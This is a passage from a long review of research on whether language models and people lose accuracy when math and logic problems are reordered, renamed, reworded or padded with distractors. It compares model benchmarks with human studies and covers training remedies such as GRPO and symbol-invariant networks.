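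| Model | Original accuracy | Reordered accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

These drops overstate the effect of an ordinary reordering, because the researchers had a program try different orders until a model failed, and then used the failing order if it left the problem's correct answer unchanged. The results show only that a damaging order often exists.

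Some of the reordered stories also break the usual convention of telling events in the order they happened. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. Once home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem mentions only afterward that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct answer is 240 five-dollar bills, because the loss came first and left him with 40 twenties. The printed wrong answer is 290, which comes from subtracting the ten bills at the end. The words "while getting home" make clear when the loss happened, so the model was wrong. But a writer who tells events out of order would normally say that Thomas *had* lost ten bills.

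### Later work on order

All of these models are old, but a test of GPT-5 suggests that presentation still matters, though it doesn't isolate the effect of order. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models long chains of comparisons, shuffled them and reversed the wording of some, much as "Ann is before Bob" can become "Bob is after Ann". On one set, GPT-5's accuracy was 90.5% when the reversed comparisons were mostly together at the end of the chain and 82.8% when they were at random positions. The shuffled order was the same both times, so the difference comes from the pattern of wording.

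*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) examines how models represent order internally. Each problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant ones, and the model must find G(F(3)), which is −2. Tao gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 100 problems, each in the same 50 orders. For each model, Tao averaged the internal vectors for each order, then compared the distances between these averages with the variation between problems in the same order.

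The more accurate models separated the orders of the 50 versions more clearly in their representations, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three variants of the task. The last was no longer significant after correction for model size (p = 0.078). Accuracy is averaged over all the orders, so an accurate model may still be inconsistent across them. The correlations don't show that tracking order helps, but they do count against the idea that a model has to discard the order of a problem to solve it well.

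### Is the published order a good one to learn?

Ordinary language models generate text from left to right, so their performance can depend on order. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), they lost accuracy when told to give the answer before the reasoning, while diffusion models, which can fill in any part of a text at any time, did not.

Order matters in training too. In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 short logic proofs, either in their normal order or reversed. The normal order raised the rate of successful proofs by 11%. In a multiplication task, models trained with the final answer before the working never got an answer right, as one would expect, since they had to produce the product before any of the steps that lead to it.

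The researchers also note that a published proof often starts with preparatory steps and only later names the lemma they were for, while the person who found the proof probably thought of the lemma first. They report this problem in 17.3% of the proofs they examined in a graduate analysis textbook, although they list nine cases among 57 theorems, which would be 15.8%. They suggest that naming the lemma first would help both students and models. Their experiments don't test this, because they reversed whole proofs, which is a much cruder change than moving one lemma forward.

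Still, the suggestion complicates the case for copying the order mathematicians use. The conventional order of a published proof makes the proof easy to check, but a model that learns to expect that order hasn't necessarily learned a good order for finding proofs.

### Why one paper says brittleness and the other communication

Chen and colleagues call models "surprisingly brittle" to the order of premises. Boguraev and colleagues reinterpret that result as sensitivity to "important communicative factors inherent in the data". They can disagree about the same behaviour because they judge it by different standards. In the logic problems, order is irrelevant by design and every answer is right or wrong, so sensitivity to order can only lower a model's score. The surprisal experiment has no wrong order and uses what mathematicians normally write as its standard. A perfect symbolic solver would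 answer every logic problem correctly but show no preference among the proofs.

The two papers' findings are compatible. A model trained on text that usually introduces things in a helpful order will learn to assign higher probability to that order, and it may then make mistakes when the order is unhelpful. Neither paper tested this by measuring both surprisal and accuracy on the same reordered problems. If models failed mostly on the orders with the highest surprisal, a learned convention would be a likely cause of the failures.

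The communicative reading explains the mistake about Thomas's lost bills fairly well. It explains much less about the logic problems, because misjudging the writer's intentions would not lead a model to invent facts about Alice.

Models also don't always react to order in the same way, though one might expect them to if they all followed a shared convention. GPT-4 Turbo did better with fully reversed rules than with half-shuffled ones, while PaLM 2-L did worst when the rules were fully reversed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a sharper difference between models in reasoning from general claims to particular cases. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

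Models can respond to the order of premises as people do and reach a wrong conclusion partly because of it. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models questions designed to provoke fallacies that people commit. Reversing the premises significantly reduced those fallacies in most of the models, and premise order has a similar effect on people.

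## Are people affected by the same changes?

Order mattered to the mathematicians Mirin interviewed. Other formally irrelevant features also affect people, including spacing, letters, keywords and superfluous numbers. Beginners often get the answer wrong as a result. Skilled people more often just take longer, but they also make mistakes, even with rules they know.

### Spacing and the order of operations

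Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked undergraduates whether equations like this one are true for all values of the letters:

a+b × c+d = c+d × a+b

This equation isn't always true. Multiplication comes before addition, so if a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the right side is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. But the spacing makes it look like (a + b)(c + d) = (c + d)(a + b), which is always true.

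Each student judged 240 equations. The spacing supported the correct grouping in a third of them, suggested the wrong grouping in another third, and was even in the rest. Half the equations also served as controls, because adding before multiplying would have led to the same verdict. If odd spacing merely confused people, it should have lowered accuracy on the controls too.

Among the 44 students in the analysis, accuracy on the control equations was only 2 points lower with misleading spacing than with helpful spacing. On the other equations, it fell from 93.7% to about 55%, not much better than guessing. The students had been reminded of the order of operations in the instructions, had no time limit, and saw a tick or a cross after every answer. The gap shrank over the session but was still 14 points at the end.

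In three more experiments, Landy and Goldstone replaced the spacing with other cues. They drew ovals around some terms, used terms that looked alike, or chose letters that are neighbours in the alphabet. For example, the neighbours p and q in a + p × q + z support the correct grouping, while the neighbours in r + s × b + c suggest adding first. The table shows how many students did better with each kind of cue on the equations where the order of operations mattered.

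| Cue | Better with helpful cue | Better with misleading cue | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovals | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Similar-looking terms | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Neighbouring letters | 36 | 14 | 15 |

The last row is the closest human counterpart to a surface rename. Changing the letters affected how well students applied a rule from school. The effect was much smaller than that of spacing, and 29 of the 65 students didn't show it.

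These students lost accuracy when a problem's form changed but its meaning didn't, so they were brittle in the sense used here. They answered quickly, averaging a little over two seconds on the spacing problems they got right, so they are more comparable to a model that has to answer immediately than to one that writes out its steps.

### The equals sign

Many children read the equals sign as an instruction to calculate, so they reject true equations. Kieran's 1981 review, *Concepts Associated with the Equality Symbol*, describes a study by Behr, Erlwanger and Nichols of children in grades 1 to 6. When the researchers showed them 4 + 5 = 3 + 6, they commonly objected that the answer should come after the sign, "not another problem". The children then split the equation into 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 6 = 9. Sixth graders explained 3 = 3 as a version of something like 6 − 3 = 3. Behr and colleagues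 found no evidence that this view changed as children moved up through the grades.

Kieran's review reports typical answers rather than counts, so it shows that children read the sign this way but not how many do. Teaching can help. In lessons Kieran helped run, six pupils aged 12 to 14 built equations with several operations on both sides, and most became comfortable with them.

Traces of the habit last much longer. Kieran shows the work of a calculus student who found the correct derivative but put an equals sign between the function and its derivative, as if the sign meant "next step". *Continuity in Representation Between Children and Adults* (McNeil, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reports that arithmetic knowledge hinders undergraduates in algebra, so more practice with arithmetic may even strengthen the habit.

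Boguraev and colleagues cite both children and expert mathematicians as evidence that people don't read equations symmetrically. But only the children's habit makes them wrong about the mathematics, because they objected to the equation itself, while the mathematicians objected to the order in which someone had written a true equation.

### Letters in algebra and names in programs

A variable name that looks helpful can mislead a beginner. Asquith, McNeil and colleagues (2010), in *A is for apple*, gave 322 middle-school students a story problem with an expression such as 4c + 3b, where c is the price of a cake and b the price of a brownie. The expression means the cost of four cakes and three brownies, but a student who takes c to stand for "cake" will read it as a list of the items.

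The researchers randomly assigned the students to see c and b, x and y, or two Greek letters. Wrong interpretations were most common with c and b, and that group was also the most likely to treat the letters as labels for objects. Their textbooks used such letters fairly often and correctly, so faulty examples don't explain the mistake. Renaming therefore affected these students' accuracy, but in the opposite direction from PutnamGAP, where descriptive names reduced models' accuracy the least.

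Greek letters cause other difficulties later on. Arnell, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *Psi equals craziness*, interviewed four advanced physics students in the United States, and two of them mistook a handwritten ν (nu) for a v. One complained that mathematics and physics courses swap θ and φ for the angles in spherical coordinates. Another had seen τ used for torque, for proper time and in a formula for air resistance. The interviews show that a rename which breaks a convention can require extra effort even from advanced students, but with four volunteers and no test scores, they can't show that changing letters makes physics students solve fewer problems.

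Programmers provide better evidence about experts. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers with 3 to 20 years' experience to work out what six short pieces of real code did. For each piece, some developers saw the original variable names and others began with a, b, c and so on. Those who began with letters saw the real names only in stages, after giving an answer or after ten minutes.

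For three of the six pieces of code, developers who saw the original names reached a correct explanation significantly faster. For the other three there was no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to the original names, some of which were misleading. In a master's thesis on the experiment, Avidan concludes that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones and can lead to errors. The models tested on PutnamGAP showed no such difference. But the experiment had only nine developers, and explaining code is a different task from solving a Putnam problem.

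*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* reports a larger experiment, in which 88 Java developers looked for mistakes in short programs. They found errors of meaning about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. Names made no difference for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without understanding the program. So descriptive names seem to help people understand what the code does.

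### Misleading keywords and superfluous numbers

Word problems can contain a keyword that suggests the wrong operation. Suppose Mark has 12 trees, 5 more than Aisha, and the question is how many Aisha has. The word "more" suggests adding, which gives 17, but the answer is 7. People typically make more errors and take longer on such problems than on problems where the keyword matches the operation.

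Hegarty et al. (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, propose that unsuccessful solvers plan their solution from the numbers and keywords in a problem, while successful solvers first build a mental model of the situation. The unsuccessful strategy closely resembles what Mirzadeh and colleagues saw in models that multiplied whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

This comparison can show how the two groups differ in their approach, but it can't show that skill protects people from misleading keywords, because the successful group was defined as those who made no errors on the misleading problems.

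Boguraev and colleagues accept that keyword strategies are typical of weaker solvers, such as children who learn to add up all the numbers whenever they see "in total". This limits how far one can use the Communicative Math Hypothesis to defend a model that does the same, because a good human reader would use the rest of the sentence.

Young children can be sensitive to wording even when no keyword misleads them. *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* (2023) recounts an experiment by Hudson with kindergarteners. Given five birds and three worms, they found it much easier to say how many birds wouldn't get a worm than how many more birds than worms there were. Both answers are two, but the first question also suggests a method, giving each bird a worm and counting the birds left over. Since this wording makes the problem easier, the change doesn't strictly preserve meaning.

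Irrelevant numbers also mislead children. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 second and third graders that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an age from the numbers. Like a model that subtracts Oliver's small kiwis, they used irrelevant numbers, apparently because they assumed that every number in a school problem has a use. But the captain problem has no answer, while the kiwi problem can be solved by ignoring the extra fact.

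Recognising that a fact is irrelevant may not be enough to keep it out of mind. Pupils who are poor at word problems can pick out what is relevant when asked, but they remember more of the irrelevant information than good solvers do, and this is part of their difficulty. None of this evidence shows how often a competent adult would make the kiwi mistake.

### Does skill remove the errors?

A recent experiment suggests that misleading spacing only slows most adults down, but leads a minority to make a great many errors. Sroka, Obidziński and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial biases in arithmetic*, gave 201 adults 200 short calculations, using a task adapted from Landy and Goldstone's *Proximity and precedence in arithmetic* (2010). For 3 × 4 + 8, the choices were 20 (the correct answer), 36 (the result of adding first), 18 and 38. On average, misleading spacing made participants slower and less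 accurate.

In a poster on the same experiment (*Spatial Biases in Arithmetic*), Obidziński, Sroka and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis without 25 people who had scored below 25% in at least one condition. The effect on accuracy was no longer significant, but people were still clearly slower with misleading spacing, and their mistakes were still more likely to come from adding first.

The other 25 seem to have based their answers on the spacing rather than simply misunderstanding the task. With four choices, guessing gives 25%, so someone who scores much lower is choosing wrong answers systematically. Sroka and colleagues report that these people did very well with helpful spacing and made extremely many errors with misleading spacing. Leaving them out removes the people who show the effect most strongly.

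The participants also took a timed arithmetic test. Higher scores went with faster responses on the main task (a correlation of −0.64 with response time) and, more weakly, with greater accuracy (0.21). These correlations are for overall performance, so they don't show whether people who are good at arithmetic are less affected by spacing.

Other results on spacing are mixed. In an online experiment with 2,152 school students, those who saw misleading spacing made more errors, but an online replication with college students found no effect on accuracy or typical response time.

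Physics exams give more direct evidence about skill. When similar groups of university students received the same questions with either numbers or letters for the quantities, scores differed most in the bottom quarter of the class. The top quarter rarely did worse with letters. Replacing numbers with letters is a bigger change than renaming a variable, because the solver has to carry the letters through to the end. The results are therefore some evidence that strong students can cope with an unfamiliar form without losing accuracy.

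The evidence on whether these changes affect experts' accuracy is more limited than it seems. The experiments with programmers mainly measured how long people took to reach a correct explanation or find a mistake, so the effects they could detect were mainly on speed. Skill probably greatly reduces errors, but Landy and Goldstone's undergraduates got many equations wrong even though they knew the order of operations.

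### Models and people on the same problems

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) tested models for three effects known from research on children. Children do better when a keyword in the problem matches the operation. They also find stories about giving and receiving easier than stories that compare two amounts, and addition harder when they have to carry a digit. The models showed the first two effects but not the carrying effect.

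This pattern makes sense if models pick up reading habits from human text but calculate differently from people. It also fits Naganna and colleagues' finding that models don't add in columns as children do. But Opedal and colleagues compared the models with published findings about children, and didn't have children solve the same problems.

Negi and colleagues tested people on the GSM-Identity problems, and models with around 7 billion parameters roughly matched them. But those problems add a calculation, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a new name or an irrelevant sentence.

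The best-known tests have no human baseline, because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on the GSM-Symbolic or NoOp problems, and Hao and colleagues did not test people on PutnamGAP. Mirzadeh and colleagues' expectation that a schoolchild's performance would vary less when the names change is therefore untested. It may well be right for simple word problems, but it isn't obvious, since changing letters was enough to affect undergraduates' judgements about algebra.

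Measuring how name changes affect people would also take many participants. Someone who has solved the problem about Mark's trees already knows how to solve the one about Aisha's roses, so each version would need different people. Suppose new names lowered human accuracy from 90% to 89%, a larger drop than the average that Xu and colleagues found in models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need nearly 15,000 independent answers to each version. Distractors would be much easier to study, since a drop of 20 or 30 percentage points would show up in a small class.

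Even closely matching errors in people and models could have different causes. Landy and Goldstone attribute their results to vision, because people see closely spaced symbols as a group. A language model given the same equation as text receives a sequence of tokens, so any effect of spacing would have to come from what it learned about such sequences.

Human habits can still explain why a model expects certain things. People usually put less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign, and many typesetting programs do the same, so spacing is normally a good guide to the structure of a formula. But Landy and Goldstone's students knew that spacing shouldn't count, and they were still wrong when it led them to misjudge an equation. A model is also wrong when it follows the habits of school problems and subtracts Oliver's small kiwis.

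## Can models be made indifferent to names and wording, and what is lost?

Attempts to fix trained models by scaling attention heads or adding steering vectors corrected only some failures. Other methods change the training, the problem's text or the network's design, and several of these make models less sensitive to names and wording. But a name sometimes carries information needed to solve the problem, and a small change in wording sometimes changes the correct answer, so making a model less sensitive to them can also make it less accurate.

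### Training on many wordings

The simplest method is to train a model on many copies of each problem with new names, numbers or phrasing. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that this takes a lot of generated data.

A model may also learn only the wordings it practises. Using the ordering tasks from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of equivalent wordings, and it reached 100% accuracy on the relations it had practised. When the problems described lines of people using "in front of" and "behind", which it had not practised, it gave both versions the same answer 58.0% of the time, compared with 57.3% before training. Random yes-or-no answers would match half the time.

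Reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) worked much better. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. On twelve relations left out of training, the share of matching answers rose from 60.0% to 83.5%, and accuracy on the original wording rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. However, with "in front of" and "behind", answers still matched no more often than chance in lines of 256 people or more.

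The reward was one point for a correct answer, plus a bonus if the answer agreed with the model's answers to other versions. The bonus had no effect because GRPO compared only the four answers to a single version and rescaled their rewards. Since every answer was yes or no and the correct one always earned more, only the number of correct answers mattered after rescaling. With a redesigned reward, the bonus could affect training, but it raised agreement by just 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, no more than the usual difference between runs. The improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers to varied wordings rather than from the consistency bonus.

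Reworded copies can also be wrong. *FormInv* (2026) tests models on restatements of theorems verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An audit of 15 paraphrases of one type found that seven did not mean the same as the original.

If rewording a training problem accidentally changes its correct answer, the harm depends on the kind of answer. *Harder Is Better* (2026) describes training on reformulated problems that are supposed to keep the original final answer. If the answer changes, the model is very unlikely to guess the old one, so all its attempts get zero reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so the model learns nothing from that problem. On a yes-or-no question, however, the model can give the old answer, which is now wrong, and be rewarded for it.

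### Rewarding the formula behind a problem

Gao and colleagues took a different approach and trained models to find the formula that many versions of a problem share. For the problem about Mark's trees, their method would work like this:

1. A language model replaces the numbers with symbols, so that Mark has in0 trees and plants in1 more.
2. The trained model breaks the question into smaller ones and answers in symbols: out0 = in0 + in1.
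3. A script extracts the formula from the answer.
4. An equation solver puts 12 and 13 back and returns 25.

In training, the model earns one reward if its formula leads to the right answer and another for resembling a reference formula:

r = r_max · (1 − d / L)

The distance d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one formula into the other, and L is the length of the longer formula. The reference out0 = in0 + in1 has five symbols. Replacing the plus with a minus gives d = 1 and scores 80% of the maximum. Swapping the inputs to get in1 + in0, which is still correct, gives d = 2 and scores only 60%. The reward for the right answer should make up for this, but the resemblance measure is itself sensitive to notation.

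The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first two columns use the GSM-Symbolic questions and the other three use GSM8K.

| Method | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Original GSM8K | Reworded | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight solved examples in the prompt | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.0 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 90.4 | 81.5 |
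| AbstRaL without reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 78.5 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 82.3 |

With new names and numbers, accuracy dropped by 0.8 points under AbstRaL, compared with 7.3 points with solved examples. More than half of that difference came from a lower score on the original problems. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on questions it saw in earlier training, which may be right. But AbstRaL brought no gain on reworded problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning handled distractors almost as well. The benefit was much clearer for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 38% to 44% on the originals and from 34.0% to 44.6% on the changed versions.

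### Rewriting the problem before solving it

A model can also put a problem into a clearer form first. In *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 rewrote 30 hard mathematical brainteasers in the style of competition problems, and all three models tested then solved more of them. Some of the gain may be due to o3, since turning a story into mathematics is part of solving the problem.

In *RM-PoT* (2025), a single model rewrites the problem several ways, writes a program for each version and takes the most common answer. Voting can correct an error caused by the original wording, but not one that the model makes in most versions.

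*Same Task, Different Statement* requires a rewrite to keep the facts, conditions, goal and answer format, and bars the rewriter from seeing the answer. It tests rewrites that split a problem into subgoals, recast it as another type of task (such as checking or optimising), or remove the story. Picking the best version of each problem after seeing the results raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points. That figure overstates the benefit, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, though extra attempts at the original wording raised accuracy much less.

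Without the results to go by, choosing well is difficult. When GPT-4o picked the rewrite from the problem's text alone, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by 5.6 points. Random choices raised it by 0.8. So a standard form that suits one problem can hurt another, and a model's own guess about which to use can be worse than none. (The simple rule that gained 11 points had learned from results on earlier problems.)

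A separate translator also has to understand the original text, so it can misread the same sentence the solver would have misread. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), a study of mathematics embedded in stories, found that training one model on the whole task made it more robust, while training a dedicated model to set up the problem did not.

### Programs and formal statements

Python gives the same result whether a variable is called x or roses, and Lean ignores the names of bound variables. A program also does the arithmetic, which is why code prompts removed much of the accuracy drop in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic. But a language model still has to write the program from the original text.

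In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (2026), Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University measured what this achieves. They used families of problems from GSM8K and MATH with the same solution procedure but different numbers, and did not change names or phrasing. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K when models reasoned in words and when they wrote programs.

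| Model | Original, words | New numbers, words | Original, program | New numbers, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 72.5 | 88.9 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0 | 81.1 | 97.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3 | 72.6 | 94.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.0 | 73.8 | 96.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 55.9 |

Requiring models to write programs narrowed the gap between their accuracy on the original problems and on the new versions for every model. For Qwen 3 8B, it narrowed only because accuracy on the originals fell sharply, and the model solved fewer of the new versions too. Nath and colleagues also found that requiring code introduces new kinds of failure, such as programs that crash or break the required format.

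Errors in the test cause part of the remaining gaps. About 8% of the expected answers for the new GSM8K versions are wrong, so a perfect solver would score around 92%. These errors could account for up to 8 of the 18 points Llama 4 Maverick lost when reasoning in words, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing the faulty items changes the gaps only modestly.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K problems paired with correct programs. In half of the experiment, they also replaced names and numbers with typed variables such as alice_books. With or without this masking, accuracy on the new versions rose from 69.2% to 74.6%, and the gap between these and the original problems shrank only from 14.4 points to 13.7.

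Zhou and colleagues call the result "consistency without correctness", meaning that the model learned to fail in the same way across a family. This understates the improvement on GSM8K. Once they corrected for rounding, the number of families in which the model solved the original but failed at least one new version fell from 431 to about 212. Their description fits the wider results better, because accuracy on MATH fell slightly and the model gained little on GSM8K when it reasoned in words instead of code.

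### A network that cannot tell names apart

Training can make a model less sensitive to names, but it can't guarantee that names have no effect. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) builds that guarantee into the network by modifying the transformer, the design behind most language models. Such names include the variables a, b and c in the logical formula a ∧ (b ∨ ¬c), which means "a, and either b or not c".

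The network first makes a copy of the formula, called a stream, for each variable. Each stream marks its own variable as "this" and all the others as "other":

| Stream | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| a | this ∧ (other ∨ ¬other) |
| b | other ∧ (this ∨ ¬other) |
| c | other ∧ (other ∨ ¬this) |

It then processes all the streams with the same weights. Within stream a, b and c are indistinguishable, and "other or not other" looks always true. To fix this, the network also builds a shared view that every stream can use. It averages the streams, then restores each variable's representation from its own stream wherever that variable occurs.

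To write its answer, the network averages the streams' scores for ordinary symbols such as 0 and 1, and takes the score for each variable from that variable's own stream. Renaming the variables only puts the streams in a different order. Since the weights are the same in every stream and an average doesn't depend on order, it follows that

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

where M is the network, x the input and f any renaming. If someone swaps a and b in the formula, they swap in the answer too.

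Işık and Li tested the design on a simple copying task and two logic problems. In the first logic problem, the network had to find truth values that satisfy a formula. In the second, it had to produce a sequence of events that satisfies a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes events over time. They compared the design with a standard network and with one trained on randomly renamed variables. In some tests they made training harder, either by always introducing the variables in the same order or by using a tenth of the data.

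Consistency in the table is 100% if all renamings of a five-variable formula lead to the same answer once the renaming is undone, and 0% if they all lead to different ones.

| Training data | Network | Correct, logic | Consistency, logic | Correct, temporal logic | Consistency, temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Standard | 95.6 | 76.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 |
| Fixed order | Standard | 41.6 | 10.7 | 34.1 | 40.9 |
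| Fixed order | Random renaming | 93.9 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Fixed order | Symbol-invariant | 98.0 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
| One tenth | Standard | 63.3 | 53.3 | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| One tenth | Random renaming | 57.5 | 95.1 | 89.5 | 97.8 |
| One tenth | Symbol-invariant | 70.4 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 |
| General training | GPT-5.2 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

When data was plentiful, random renaming made the standard network mostly indifferent to names. With a tenth of the data, it made the network more consistent but less accurate on ordinary logic. The symbol-invariant network was more consistent and more accurate, presumably because it didn't have to learn from examples that names are interchangeable.

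GPT-5.2's result on ordinary logic is a case of sensitivity without brittleness. Five variables can be renamed in 120 ways, and a score of 1.0% means the model gave about 119 different answers on average. Nearly all of them were correct, which is possible because one formula can have many solutions. The test doesn't show that the names caused the variation, since GPT-5.2 might also answer the same formula differently on a second attempt.

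The guarantee has practical limits. The network needs more computation as the number of variables grows. Işık and Li tested at most ten, while a long program can have hundreds. The network also can't introduce a variable that is missing from the input, as a proof does when it begins "let ε be positive". And someone has to specify which symbols are interchangeable, which is easy in a logical formula but harder in English prose, where the letter "a" may be a variable or an article.

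An existing network can be converted, but its scores drop somewhat. After five rounds of further training, converted versions of the small logic networks scored 90.6% on ordinary logic, down from 95.6%, and 95.1% on temporal logic, down from 98.0%. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a large language model solving word problems.

### When a name is evidence

A model that ignored names would do worse at predicting measurements, as Ma and colleagues' experiments with scientific tables show. These are the gains in R² over nameless columns for four kinds of column name, with five example rows:

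| Column names | Gain in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with the values rescaled | 0.234 |
| Shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Taken from another field | −0.063 |

Without names, the median R² was almost zero, and correct names reduced the squared error by roughly a third. With 100 example rows, the gain in R² was only 0.04, because the rows already provided most of the information that the names could.

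A second experiment isolated the effect of names. The deflection of a rectangular beam is proportional to 1/(width × depth³). Ma and colleagues gave models examples in which width and depth were equal, so the models couldn't tell from the numbers which input mattered more. They then asked about beams with unequal sides. A beam 200 wide and 100 deep bends four times as much as one 100 wide and 200 deep, but a solver can tell which number is the depth only from the names.

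Across 25 tasks of this kind, the models' predictions generally followed the names and usually reversed when the researchers swapped them. With neutral descriptions, the models showed no preference. A model trained to ignore names would show no preference even when names were given, and it could not recover the information in them by reasoning.

In a closed algebra problem, by contrast, the text determines the answer. A name may help a solver think of a method, but it is not evidence about the solution.

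When names are wrong, relying on them also makes models follow examples less closely. In twelve of the tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced all five examples with ones that contradicted the names. On a scale from 1 (following the names) to −1 (following the contradicting examples), the models scored −0.86 with neutral descriptions but only −0.24 with the misleading names.

### Small edits that change the method

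Models can also fail by reacting too little to a change. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two slightly edited versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The simple edit changed the answer but the original method still worked, while the hard edit made that method fail. The table shows percentage accuracy.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
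| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The drops alone don't show that models applied the old method, because the researchers designed the hard versions to be more difficult. The wrong solutions are better evidence. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet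 reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12.

In another case, the original problem asked for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited one asked for the smallest. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini found 10 and 13 and gave both. It was right in the other 15, so it could answer the edited question, but not reliably.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of these two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to old methods or assumptions. These counts are small, and the classification involves judgement.

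Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped models on some problems and misled them on others. With this addition, the large proprietary models solved some hard problems they had missed before, equal in number to 24–40% of their earlier errors. They also missed some they had answered correctly before, equal in number to 18–40% of those earlier errors. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues suspect that careless training on a narrow range of problems would also make models worse at hard edits, but they did not test this.

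If every pair of similar problems in the training data has the same solution, a model is never penalized for ignoring the differences between them. It could plausibly learn to treat all similar texts alike, which is wrong for the round-table problem. Renaming can change dozens of words without affecting the answer, while changing a single number can alter it. Training would therefore need both similar problems with the same answer and similar problems with different answers.

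### Testing for both errors

A test that only checks for invariance can reward a worse model. When the researchers behind the ordering tasks switched off selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B, matching answers rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 64.5% to 59.0%. A test therefore needs some edits that change the answer as well, as in these versions of the problem about Mark's trees:

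| Change | Correct answer | What a failure may show |
|---|---|---|
| None (a second attempt) | 25 | Chance variation |
| Aisha and roses instead of Mark and trees | 25 | Brittleness |
| "He plants 20 more" | 32 | Repeating the old answer |
| "He plants 13 more for each of them" | 168 | Applying the old method |

The last version may simply be harder, so the tester should also record which wrong answer the model gives. An answer of 25 suggests that the model added as before, while 158 looks like an arithmetic error.

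The results for the two versions of each task also have to stay paired, because overall scores can be similar even when the model solves different tasks in each version. On the ordering tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% with the original wording and 72.0% with the equivalent one. It solved both versions of 54.6% of the tasks, neither version of 12.6%, and only one version of 32.9%. Chance explains much of that last figure. In a separate run on shorter lines, the model's answers matched 78.9% of the time when it received the same text twice, and 68.5% when the second text was reworded.

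## Does this sensitivity count as brittleness?

If changing the names in a problem makes a model's correct answer wrong, that is brittleness by the definition used here, whatever the cause. Researchers still disagree about what such failures show, and about whether other kinds of sensitivity to wording are defects at all. Some conclude from such failures that models don't reason. Boguraev and colleagues would prefer to keep much of the sensitivity and use it.

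### The argument that it is a flaw

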